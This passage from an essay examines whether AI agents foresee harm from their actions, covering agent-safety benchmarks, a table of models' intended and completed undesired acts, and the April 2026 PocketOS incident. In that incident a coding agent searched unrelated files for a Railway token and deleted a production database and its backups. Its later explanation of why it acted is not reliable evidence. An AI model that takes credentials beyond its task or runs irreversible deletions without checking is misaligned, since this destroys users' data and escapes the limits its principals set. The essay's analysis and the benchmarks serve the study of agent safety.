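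Tests can miss harm if they record too little of what an agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires recording every channel through which the agent could take a forbidden action, including files and network connections. It treats the problem as one of permission rather than ability, because users rarely list what is off limits, so an agent can finish its task sensibly and still do something nobody authorized.

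*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses reworded instructions to bring out harmful behaviour. An instruction scores highly if its most natural reading is safe and it doesn't mention the harm, so that the agent has to go beyond the instruction to cause damage. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they don't measure how often agents do harm in everyday work.

A test that examines only a computer's final state also can't show what the agent expected to happen. *SEAM* (2026) comes closer to testing foresight. Its hazards are everyday ones, such as allergies and medicines that interact badly, and an agent can recognise each one only by combining two facts that are harmless on their own. For example, one screen might mention a guest's nut allergy, and another might show the menu the agent is about to order.

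According to the paper's subtitle, agents know the harm "and Commit It Anyway". If that is right, better prediction alone won't protect the guest. The office tests by Zhao and colleagues also suggest this, since forecasts seldom led an agent to replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. Global Community Weekly's *AI Agent Deletes Startup's Database In 9 Seconds, Founder Says* quotes a post in which the founder, Jer Crane, described the incident.

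According to Botcrawl's retelling of Crane's account, the agent had a problem with its credentials for the staging system, a separate copy of the software for testing. It searched files that weren't part of its task and found an access token for Railway, the company that hosted the data. It then used the token to delete the wrong storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also wiped the backups attached to the volume. Crane said the latest backup he could recover was three months old. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports more than 30 hours of disruption before the company got its data back.

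Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent expected to destroy the company's data and went ahead anyway. It was trying to fix a credential problem and deleted the wrong volume. It is harder to tell whether it could have predicted the loss. Deleting a volume destroys whatever is on it, so the agent mainly needed to know which volume it had. If Railway's system showed this, the agent could have checked but didn't. If there was no way to find out, not knowing what it was about to delete was still a good reason to stop.

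Failure to check seems the most likely explanation, but much of the evidence for it comes from the agent, which wrote that it had guessed when Crane asked why it had acted. Landymore, who covered the incident for Futurism, notes that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. A language model can't replay the computation behind an earlier action. It writes a plausible explanation based on the conversation, which by then included the deletion of the database and Crane's accusation. It might say it had guessed whether or not it had considered the danger. A full log of its commands would be better evidence, because it would show whether the agent had looked up the volume before deleting it.

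The agent may have known that it was going beyond its task when it took a token from unrelated files. If so, it failed to respect limits, and more foresight might not have prevented that. The loss of the database still looks like a mistake.

Shayegani and colleagues' script task is a clearer example of deletion without checking, because the researchers know what information the agent had. Both scripts were in the folder, and the agent could have read them before running either.

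In the PocketOS case, people had also made the mistake easy. According to Crane, a single command could delete the database without confirmation, and it also deleted the attached backups. Keeping recent backups elsewhere would have limited the damage no matter how little the agent foresaw.

### Whether abler models make fewer of these mistakes

Yudkowsky expected non-malicious mistakes to become rarer as intelligence grew. Shayegani and colleagues ran the most direct comparison I know of. The last column below is the number of undesired acts that agents completed divided by the number they intended.

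| Model | Intended the undesired act | Completed it | Share of intentions completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4% | 21.1% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 86.6% | 57.7% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 53% |
| Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 54% |
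| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 61% |

Llama and Qwen, the two small models, did the least damage, but only because they usually failed to carry out what they intended. Among the other models, ability alone doesn't explain which did better. GPT-5 intended the undesired act about as often as the older GPT-4.1; it was about 20 percentage points better at noticing harmful context but about 17 points worse on contradictory goals. The two Claude models and Computer-Use-Preview intended the undesired act least often, and the researchers note that models trained specifically to use computers did better than general-purpose ones. With 90 tasks per model, each rate has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, so small differences mean little.

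All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and I know of no repeat with newer ones. The PocketOS incident shows that a stronger model from 2026 can still make this kind of mistake, but one incident can't show whether such mistakes have become rarer. Even if they have, the total damage can grow as people use agents more. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per job will make two and a half times as many in total if people give it five times as many jobs.

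Foresight about late harms may also improve more slowly than coding ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is slow to confirm. A developer can penalise an agent for deleting a database as soon as the training run ends, but would have to wait years to penalise it for drilling a well that runs dry.
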